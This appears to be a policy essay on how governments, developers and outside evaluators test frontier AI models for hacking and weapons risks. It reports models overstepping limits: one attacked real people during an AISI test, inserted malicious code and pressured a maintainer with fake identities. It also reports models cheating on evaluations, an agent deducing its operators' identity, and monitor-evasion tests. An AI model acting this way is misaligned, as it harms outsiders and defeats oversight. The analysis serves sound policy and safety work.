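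In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. In one-to-one matching, many of them wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, although the gap varied widely between algorithms. NIST found this using a large collection of photographs, reliable labels and a fair procedure, without needing to know how any of the algorithms worked.

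AITE copies much of this design, including the sealed data, the common interface and the published names. But face recognition is easier to test than a frontier model. A matching algorithm takes two photographs and returns a similarity score, so the tester doesn't have to choose a scaffold or word a prompt well.

The companies also want to do well, because a good result from NIST helps them sell face recognition software. Each company therefore has good reason to submit its best algorithm with its best settings, and in effect does the elicitation itself. The same should be true of AITE's present tasks, since a developer would be glad to have the best model for quantum research. But a high score in the hacking test might delay a release, so the developer would not have the same reason to help.

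### What blind tests cure

Sealed data prevents a model from scoring well by remembering published answers. It also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to fail or refuse the exact tasks in a test, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to lower their emissions when they were being tested. NIST publishes every submitted model's result, so the developer can't choose which scores to show. The developer can still choose not to enter, or try the model on similar data first and enter only if the results look good.

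Blind testing does nothing about weak elicitation, and can even make the resulting error more harmful. Suppose a model has seen the solutions to a quarter of the networks in a published hacking test and always succeeds on those. On unfamiliar networks it succeeds in 20% of attempts with a good scaffold and 8% with a plain one. Its scores would be:

| | Plain scaffold | Good scaffold |
|---|---|---|
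| Published networks | 31% | 40% |
| Sealed networks | 8% | 20% |

The model's real ability is 20%. If officials call for action at 14%, the published test gives the right warning with either scaffold, but only because memorised answers raise the score. Sealing the data removes that error. With the plain scaffold, the model then scores below the threshold, and the result looks more trustworthy because a neutral agency ran the test blind.

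Repeated entries can slowly weaken a blind test too. A developer that submits 30 slightly different versions and advertises the best score benefits from luck in the same way as a tester who tries 30 prompts on one set of tasks. NIST can limit how often each company enters, as it does in face recognition, and refresh the test data. It can do both without inside knowledge of a model, but these measures won't stop a model from recognising a test and behaving differently.

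NIST could also let developers contribute their knowledge of a model without showing them the sealed tasks. It could publish a practice set of similar networks for the developer to tune a scaffold on. The developer would then submit the scaffold with the model, and NIST would run both on the sealed networks. This follows the Network's division between tuning and evaluation data, except that a different organisation would hold each part.

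For quantum dots, that would probably be enough. For hacking, NIST would also need a scaffold built by someone who wants the model to succeed. It would have to run the model with that scaffold on the same sealed networks and count the higher score. Testers at NIST's AI centre could supply the scaffold, as could an outside company such as Scale AI, which already has a partnership with the centre.

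## Government teams that test models themselves

UK AISI and CAISI employ their own testers, who can build scaffolds and try to find the upper limit of what a model can do. They don't lose sales when a model scores high on hacking tests, and they can use what they learn from one company's model when they test another's.

### UK AISI's simulated company networks

UK AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether a model could carry out a whole attack, rather than solve separate hacking puzzles. The network has about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

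The Last Ones was an easy target because it had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way through. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say how the model would do against a well-defended one. AISI also warned that undefended networks would soon be so easy to attack that they could not be used to tell the strongest models apart.

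AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, the network of an imaginary company that does sensitive research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review its security design. This time the designers left no deliberate way in. A model starts on a computer connected to the network, without a login, and has to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems. The testers give it only that objective.

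AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed. The results across AISI's networks in 2026 were:

| Published | Network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
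| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI turned off GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber safeguards for the tests, which took place between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release. The results therefore don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the model.

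A mistake in the router's settings also made the test easier than AISI intended. It let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though they still had no passwords. AISI treats the result as showing what an attacker who already has a foothold could do, and the next version of Zero Energy will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

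The simulation differed from a real company in other ways. AISI had turned off a Windows protection for stored passwords because it worked badly there, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. Automatic defences were running, but nobody was watching for intruders, so the test did not measure whether a model could avoid being caught.

Within those limits, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in a row are strong evidence of its ability. A model with a 78% chance of success per run would do this only about 5% of the time, so Astra's real success rate on this network is probably higher than 78%. Better scaffolds, a larger budget or human help might also have made it faster or more capable, so AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling".

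GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are much weaker evidence because, as AISI acknowledges, the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Poor elicitation can hide an ability, but it can't make a model succeed at an attack it is incapable of. A government team with only four days and no inside knowledge can therefore show that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can show that the model is safe.

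### What officials learn from running tests

In AISI's first attempt with the Cooling Tower network, in April, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers. People could easily misread this failure as evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Someone writing a test of industrial hacking could therefore start some attempts beyond the office network.

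AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the newer version of the same model then completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. A law that required tests only when a developer announced a new model could miss an improvement like this.

Running tests also shows officials where their scoring rules are weak. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A scoring rule needs to specify which shortcuts don't count as success, and testers often learn about them only by reading the logs of models that used them.

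AISI learned its most serious lesson from an accident that same month, while it was comparing seven models on two simulated networks with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, models took action against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence that the actions had caused harm, but said that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

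The design of the test was partly to blame. In some runs, faulty instructions led the model to treat the task as impossible within the rules, but it also broke out of the task's limits in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had allowed internet access so that models could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

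AISI now requires a specific reason for internet access and is adding live monitoring, along with checks that each task can be solved within the rules. Zero Energy ran with internet access off. In September AISI also published a simulated test of the behaviour that caused the accident, and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

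Other public bodies can copy these precautions without repeating the mistake. But the accident is a reason to be cautious about government testing, because a team that removes a model's safeguards can cause the harm it is trying to prevent. AISI planned to have METR review the incident independently.

### What governments know that developers do not

Intelligence agencies know how foreign states break into networks and which defences stop them. AISI can draw on some of this knowledge through the NCSC. It also relies on the private companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, which helped write the advanced tasks in its set of 95 hacking puzzles (The Decoder, 2026). Developers can hire such companies too, so the government's particular advantage is its secret knowledge of attacks, targets and defences.

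That advantage is greatest for nuclear weapons. Much of the information about designing them is classified, so a developer may be unable to write a realistic test or recognise a dangerous answer. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began working with Anthropic in 2024 to test Claude models for nuclear risks. It later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that help distinguish a question about building a weapon from one about nuclear power or medicine.

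Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. In August 2025 it reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. Because the NNSA knew what to look for and Anthropic knew how to build a filter that would work in its product, neither had to acquire the other's expertise. The accuracy figure measures how well the classifier sorts conversations, but it does not show how much Claude could help a weapons programme if someone got past the classifier.

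Governments also have secure computers for classified work, but running a test on a government system doesn't automatically make it secure. In early 2026 AISI placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. An agent that did this during a classified test might learn a great deal about what officials fear.

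A government team can also compare several companies' models under the same conditions. A developer can test a rival's public product, but the rival's safeguards may hide what the model can do. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years or so, and developers often let it turn the safeguards off.

Officials can use AISI's comparisons of open and closed models to estimate how much time they have to prepare. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had hacking ability similar to that of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays this small, a government that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model may have only about half a year before anyone can download a model with the same ability. AISI cautions that the result does not predict whether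 open models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

### CAISSI's reports on Chinese and American models

In late 2024 the US and UK institutes jointly tested two American models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before their release, and AISI announced the tests. Since then, the American centre's reports have focused on Chinese models, because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of them. NIST explains this directive in a 2025 report that compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were private tests that the centre had built with other federal agencies.

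American models therefore appear mainly for comparison. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. This is compatible with the smaller gap that AISI estimated, because AISI looked only at hacking while CAISI combined results from several fields.

CAISI combines them using a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so a model gets more credit for solving tasks that most models fail. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1) to about 91% (odds of 10 to 1).

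In July 2026 the British and American teams jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks that involve turning known flaws in web browser software into working attacks. The most serious result is the ability to run any code on the target. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi never achieved this, while the strongest models did so on 20 tasks on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

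These results show Kimi's minimum level of ability. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, so a model that Moonshot was about to let anyone download could sometimes attack a weakly defended network without human help. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so refusals probably do not explain its lower scores.

The tests could not establish the full extent of Kimi's abilities. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the teams to a few hacking tests, and CAISI estimated Kimi's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. The teams published their results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and they reported no fine-tuning. A criminal group with the weights could train the model on hacking tasks and might get considerably better results.

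CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has a similar limit. The centre tested whether carefully worded prompts could get past the model's safeguards, and found it potentially more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models. But NIST notes that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards anyway. The result is useful to a company choosing a chatbot for its customers, but it is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

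According to CAISI (2026), the full assessment of GLM-5.2 also used Z.ai's self-reported results. Government testers can save time this way, but they inherit any weakness in the developer's methods.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave a much larger role in testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process works like this:

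1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the development of a classified benchmark for hacking ability and set a threshold. They consult NIST.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing reaches the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
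4. The developer can give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen their defences before it is more widely available.

The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence or permit, so a developer can refuse to take part. One that does take part could offer less than the 30-day maximum. Even 30 days contain only about 21 working days, roughly the time the EU's code gives as appropriate for most evaluations.

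The threshold is based only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI's voluntary agreements could still cover it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also notes that the order relies on existing funding and doesn't make clear who will do some of the technical work. Collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers.

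The administration has not always relied on voluntary cooperation. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Developers may now cooperate to avoid similar treatment, but they can't easily plan for it if they don't know what test result would lead the government to act.

In August a White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). In September CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that there was still no public definition of a covered frontier model and no explicit public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

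### How much of a test to keep secret

Keeping the tasks in a hacking test secret stops developers from training on them. It also protects the public, because a detailed account of a successful attack could help criminals. The models that broke into Zero Energy did original security research and built some of their own tools, so an attacker who read a full log might learn techniques that defenders have never seen.

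The exact threshold is a harder case, because a developer that knew it might adjust its model or testing to stay just below it. But officials could describe the threshold in words, for example as the ability to break into a well-defended company without human help, and keep the corresponding score secret. The public could then debate whether the threshold was too high.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. AISI published the error in Zero Energy's router settings, so readers can take it into account. If the NSA made the same mistake in a classified test, very few people could notice. A weak scaffold would be worse, because officials might let a dangerous model pass and no one outside would know how little effort had gone into the test.

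In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor proposes that CAISSI publish some of its evaluations alongside the classified ones. Taylor helped establish the centre in 2023 and now runs a company that develops AI with verifiable results. The public tests would start with biodefence, child safety and ways to identify AI-generated material, because NIST already works with expert groups on these subjects.

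Taylor expects the objection that public tests show adversaries what to evade, and replies that cryptographers settled this question decades ago. The algorithms that protect federal systems are public, and people trust them partly because outsiders have tried to break them. The comparison holds for only some parts of a test. A published cipher stays secure because each user has a secret key, but published test tasks have no such protection. An agency could publish its scoring rules, token limits and statistical methods and keep the tasks secret.

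Taylor also proposes that federal agencies ask for evidence from the public tests when they buy AI systems. According to NIST, the centre already has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI. Purchasing rules could give a body that can't demand access to models some influence over companies that want federal contracts. They would have little effect on models that developers don't plan to sell to the government.

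### Unpublished reports and the White House

The Associated Press reported in November, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. The centre had released its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, but by August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

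Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, also said that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that would embarrass the industry.

That fear is hard to confirm or dismiss if the centre publishes nothing about a new American model, because the public can't tell whether the centre found no danger, found a serious one or never tested the model. Publishing only on Chinese models would also give a misleading picture, even if every report were accurate. Readers would learn how far behind Chinese companies were, but much less about the dangers of the more advanced American models.

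There is also a case for bringing the centre closer to the president. According to the Associated Press, some argue that this could give it more prominence and perhaps more funding. It could also make developers more likely to act on the centre's results, since CAISI can't delay a release but the White House can put pressure on a developer. UK AISI has benefited from its ties to the prime minister, and they haven't stopped it from publishing detailed results.

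The White House needs to see the results quickly, but it doesn't need to control which ones the public sees. Congress could require CAISI to publish a short summary of every evaluation within a fixed time, for example 60 days after a model's release, and to leave out only what an official had classified. An administration could still abuse classification, but it would have to choose specific information to withhold, and Congress could ask for the reasons.

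### Federally funded research centres as assessors

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA both helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this weakens the system's credibility because nobody outside has the technical expertise and access to catch errors. The NSA may also have its own reasons to want early access to models that are good at hacking, because it gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign networks.

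The federation proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These are organisations that universities or nonprofits run mainly for the government. It suggests four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services that outside assessors have examined.

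The research centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience of AI and cybersecurity projects. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The federation accepts that another layer of assessment would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts.

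It recommends that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does. A rural hospital or a power company could then see whether it qualified for early access. Without such criteria, officials could favour politically connected companies, and the favouritism would be hard to prove.

The proposal would make assessors independent of AI developers, but less independent of the government. The federation counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies behind the benchmark as an advantage, but a centre that relies on those agencies for contracts may be reluctant to tell them their test is poor. Cybersecurity experience also doesn't guarantee skill in elicitation, which the centres would have to develop by working with frontier models. If they started only after the NSA had finished, they might have little of the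 30 days left.

They could avoid some of these problems by working alongside the NSA from the start. One centre could run a sample of the classified tasks with its own scaffold, without seeing the NSA's scores, and send its results both to the NSA and directly to the congressional committees that oversee intelligence. If the centre got a model into a network where the NSA had failed, the committees would know before the developer released the model that the official test was too weak.

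## Outside evaluators and methods written jointly with developers

A government that cannot write a test on its own can hire contractors to help, give an outside group a grant to write it, or require the developer to do so. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, proposes a way to choose between these options. Staff of outside testing organisations, including Apollo Research and SecureBio (which studies biological risks), helped write the memo, and those organisations could gain from the grants it recommends. But its criteria are useful even to someone who rejects its conclusions.

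### Four approaches and a sorting process

| Who develops the test | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute alone | Independent of developers, secure, able to use classified information | Expensive, and does little to build up expertise elsewhere |
| The institute with contractors | Adds specialist skills while officials keep oversight | Expensive, and takes coordination |
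| Outside groups with grants | Free to experiment, and able to repeat one another's work | Officials see less of how a group built its test |
| The developer | Expert and cheap | Has a conflict of interest, with little outside control |

Officials first work out who has the skills, access, money and security clearances to develop a particular test. They then ask which of these candidates would be fastest and which are independent enough for the danger at issue. If a candidate has the wrong incentives, they also ask whether a public body could tell if that candidate's test didn't work.

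The memo's abstract refers to nine criteria for these decisions, but the body lists eight, of which four concern the risk and four concern the method. The table below applies them to two tests. The first is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a biological task with and without a model's help. The second is a test for loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot easily stop it. The memo works through an example of the first but not the second.

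| Criterion | Uplift study on pathogens | Test for loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | Biologists, many of them outside AI companies | Specialists in how models deceive, who are few |
| Sensitive information | Mostly public knowledge | The developer's trade secrets |
| Urgency | High | High, since developers already use the models internally |
| Need for good incentives | High, because the public would suffer most of the harm | High, for the same reason |
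| Access to the model | Little, unless the developer will release the weights | Extensive, including versions from during training |
| Cost | Fairly low, according to the memo | High, with staff working inside the company for months |
| Expertise in the method | Running studies with human participants | Elicitation, monitoring and the model's internal workings |
| Ease of checking | Good, because another group can repeat the study | Poor, because few people can see the evidence |

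For the uplift study, the memo recommends that governments fund several outside groups, and perhaps require developers to write tests that others can verify. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, have already run such a study. They compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, across several models and sets of biology tasks. The participants did their own prompting, so the researchers needed little skill in elicitation. The drawback is that a criminal with an expert helper might get more out of a model than a novice does.

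Outside evaluators aren't suited to every test involving pathogens. Testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon may require classified information and deep access to the model, and Thurnherr and colleagues would leave that test to government.

The loss-of-control test is harder to assign. Suppose officials want to know whether a model would secretly switch off the software that monitors it inside the developer's systems. Whoever writes the test has to know how the monitoring works, what the model can do inside the company and how the developer trained it. At the first step of the sorting process, only the developer is clearly capable of writing the test. At the second step, the developer fails on independence, and officials would struggle to check its work.

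Governments can compensate by helping more people outside the companies learn to design evaluations. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest letting outsiders develop tests on the company's own servers, with a public body negotiating the access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outsiders also need to start early. The behaviour behind the break-in at Hugging Face arose well before the model was finished, so testing only the final version could not have caught it.

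Apollo hopes to do this work itself, and its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a sensible division of labour. The developer makes specific safety claims, and outsiders try to verify or refute them. For example, a developer might claim that its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. The developer uses its knowledge to write the claim, and the outsider decides where to look for exceptions.

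Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give such evaluators access, though no law required them to. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has started to receive access like that of Anthropic's employees, and METR will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but judges that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

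### DualChem, a test from a public-private partnership

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company best known for preparing training data for AI developers, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, the first test from its partnership with CAISSI. The two signed a research agreement in February 2025, when, according to FedScoop, the centre authorised Scale as the first outside evaluator to assess models on its behalf.

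DualChem deals with questions that have both legitimate and harmful uses. A question about purifying a compound, for instance, could come from a graduate student or from someone making a poison. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) and Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, describe who did what:

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing chemistry as the subject | The government |
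| Setting the scope and the categories of question | Scale, with advice from CAISSI and other government experts |
| Writing the 600 questions | Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees |
| Reviewing the questions | Evaluators with PhD-level expertise |
| Testing more than 30 models and publishing the results | Scale |
| Deciding what the results mean for policy | The government, according to Scale |

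The models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a model and 48% with one. With help, they did about as well as the average model alone and much worse than the best. If the people and the models faced equally hard questions, someone who copied the best model's answers would have gained roughly twice as much as the participants did. The measured uplift may therefore be too low.

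Scale also found that models often recognised a question as dual-use but answered it anyway. The models' danger ratings agreed only weakly with those of experts. Because the models often answered dual-use questions, refusals probably hid little of their knowledge from testers. Correct answers are not enough to make a working chemical weapon, which also takes equipment, materials and practical skill.

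Government experts shaped the scope of DualChem, and Scale supplied staff that CAISSI lacks. The weak point is CAISSI's control over the test. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, says the questions are held back so that models cannot have seen them, but Scale's announcement does not specify who owns them or whether CAISSI may run and revise the test without Scale. An agency without those rights would have to go back to its contractor to test each new model. Agencies should settle these rights in future agreements before anyone starts writing questions.

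Scale's ownership is another concern. In June 2025, four months after the agreement with the government, Meta, which trains its own advanced models, paid around $15 billion for 49% of the company, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Meta's stake carries no votes, but Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to work at Meta. Scale had also prepared data for Google and OpenAI. Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) reported that Scale hired Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive, to run the company in July 2026.

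Nothing suggests that these ties affected DualChem, but they would be hard to reconcile with the rules that evaluators themselves propose. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, says in its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) that a frontier developer should not own, govern or do other significant business with an organisation that works inside it as an evaluator. These conditions are for embedded evaluators, but the reasons for them apply just as well to a company that writes tests for the government.

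Scale AI would like to see more arrangements like DualChem. In its framework for national security, outside evaluators build the benchmarks and do the technical testing, while agencies contribute expertise and interpret the findings. Scale sells this work itself, and this arrangement would leave officials with little practice in running tests.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in June 2026

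Two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, published plans for federal regulation within eight days of each other. Anthropic's plan is its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). Khan, of the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, goes through OpenAI's plan clause by clause.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the model | CAISSI, before public release | The developer and at least one qualified independent evaluator |
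| Who works out the methods | CAISSI, for some risks together with developers, academics and other agencies | The developer, with the evaluator reviewing its analysis |
| Who can stop a release | Nobody but the developer | A government agency, possibly only through a court |
| What happens if time runs out | The developer may release the model without penalty | The agency may act against the developer if the evaluator had too little time or access |
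| What happens to state laws | Federal law replaces those on the same risks | They stay unless federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's strictest proposals |

OpenAI proposes compulsory testing for the most capable models once CAISSI has the staff and equipment. CAISSI could recommend safeguards, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Khan points out that the requirement would be least effective when CAISSI had the most models to test. Suppose CAISSI can test one model at a time, each test takes 20 working days and the legal deadline is 30. If three developers submit models on the same day, CAISSI will finish only the first in time, and the other two developers can release theirs before testing is complete.

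Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. In this example, the third developer would wait 60 working days, which would hurt a company whose rivals are also about to launch. But the developers would then have a reason to support a bigger budget for CAISI, whereas under OpenAI's rule they would benefit from a small one.

Anthropic's plan applies to developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted version, test the most capable models, question the company and publish a review of the report. The review would cover the quality of the report's reasoning, any disagreement about the level of risk, and whether the redactions were justified.

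An agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It could do so if the developer failed to publish the required documents, chose an unsuitable evaluator or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also do so if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe.

One of several optional safeguards against overreach that Anthropic lists would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If CAISSI found that a model could hack into hospitals but the developer and its evaluator disagreed, the agency could not block the model as long as the paperwork was in order. This would make it much more important who chooses the evaluator.

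A later version may be narrower still. Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft bill Anthropic floated to Congress in October would allow government action only if an evaluation found an "imminent" catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. A model that could help someone make a weapon over the following year might pose a significant risk but not an imminent one.

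Both companies have a stake in what they propose. OpenAI would keep the final say over its releases and answer to one federal law instead of several state ones. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and has METR review them, so its rules would probably burden it less than a rival that does neither. Its plan does limit its own freedom in a way that OpenAI's does not. Even so, Congress has reason to treat both proposals as starting points for negotiation, especially the clauses on who chooses the evaluator and what happens when time runs out.

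### How the choice of measurement can change the law

One of the dangers OpenAI's plan addresses is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. There is no agreed way to measure it. The plan would have CAISSI develop a measure with help from developers, who would also supply much of the data. Khan warns that whoever defines this measure decides what counts as dangerous, and that a neutral law built on industry's benchmarks would in effect be a regime set by industry.

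The choice of measure can determine whether a legal requirement applies. Suppose Congress requires extra safeguards once AI has doubled the speed of a developer's research. Coding takes up half of the researchers' time, and AI makes it four times as fast. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 50 + 50/4 = 62.5 hours, so research is 1.6 times as fast overall. Under the same law, the developer would be far over the limit if the measure covered only coding, but below it if the measure covered all research.

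Khan accepts that CAISSI needs industry's help, but proposes three safeguards: published methods, independent validation and a final version written by the public body. Publishing the method would let outsiders notice if a measure covers only coding or omits it.

To validate the measure, someone with no stake in the result would compare it with what it is supposed to represent, for example by timing a sample of research projects with and without AI. They would need access to the developer's records, because even a sound formula gives the wrong answer when the company supplies flattering data. Kalkar and colleagues would assign validation to research bodies or measurement institutes such as NIST, rather than to the evaluators who use the method.

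Final authorship lets officials rewrite or reject a developer's draft, but that is of little use if they can't see what is wrong with it. Khan thinks an official-looking institution that relies on industry's standards would be worse than a more modest one, because it would make industry's preferences look like the government's judgement. Binding requirements should also go through public consultation, with reasons given for each change. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan leaves this out.

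Governments are already writing methods with developers. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes work with the American centre on shared frameworks, datasets and procedures for testing AI. Microsoft is also working with UK AISI on ways to evaluate dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them. These methods could be used to judge Microsoft's own models. UK AISI has enough staff to try a proposed method on many companies' models before accepting it. CAISSI has far fewer staff, so it is more exposed to the problem Khan describes.

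### Licensed private evaluators

Several American states want private organisations to do much of the checking. In this approach, sometimes called a regulatory market, the government decides what evaluators must check and who is qualified, and licensed organisations compete for the work. Kalkar and colleagues list the laws so far:

| Law | What it does |
|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 (May 2026) | Starts a pilot with up to five approved evaluators, whose findings can support a company in civil court |
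| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Requires large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 (September 2026) | Lets evaluators earn official recognition, but doesn't require anyone to use them |

A federal bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by an evaluator licensed through the Commerce Department. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires audits of frontier developers. Auditors must be competent and financially independent, but the law does not name a body to decide whether they are.

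The most obvious weakness is that the company being tested usually pays the evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The factories in Gujarat also paid their own auditors, who often reported false readings. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better.

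Companies that choose their evaluator can also look for a lenient one. Suppose a model ought to fail, and each licensed evaluator has an 80% chance of failing it, independently of the others. If the developer can quietly try one after another, its chance of finding at least one that passes the model is:

| Licensed evaluators | Developer shops around | A public body assigns one at random |
|---|---|---|
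| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 20% |

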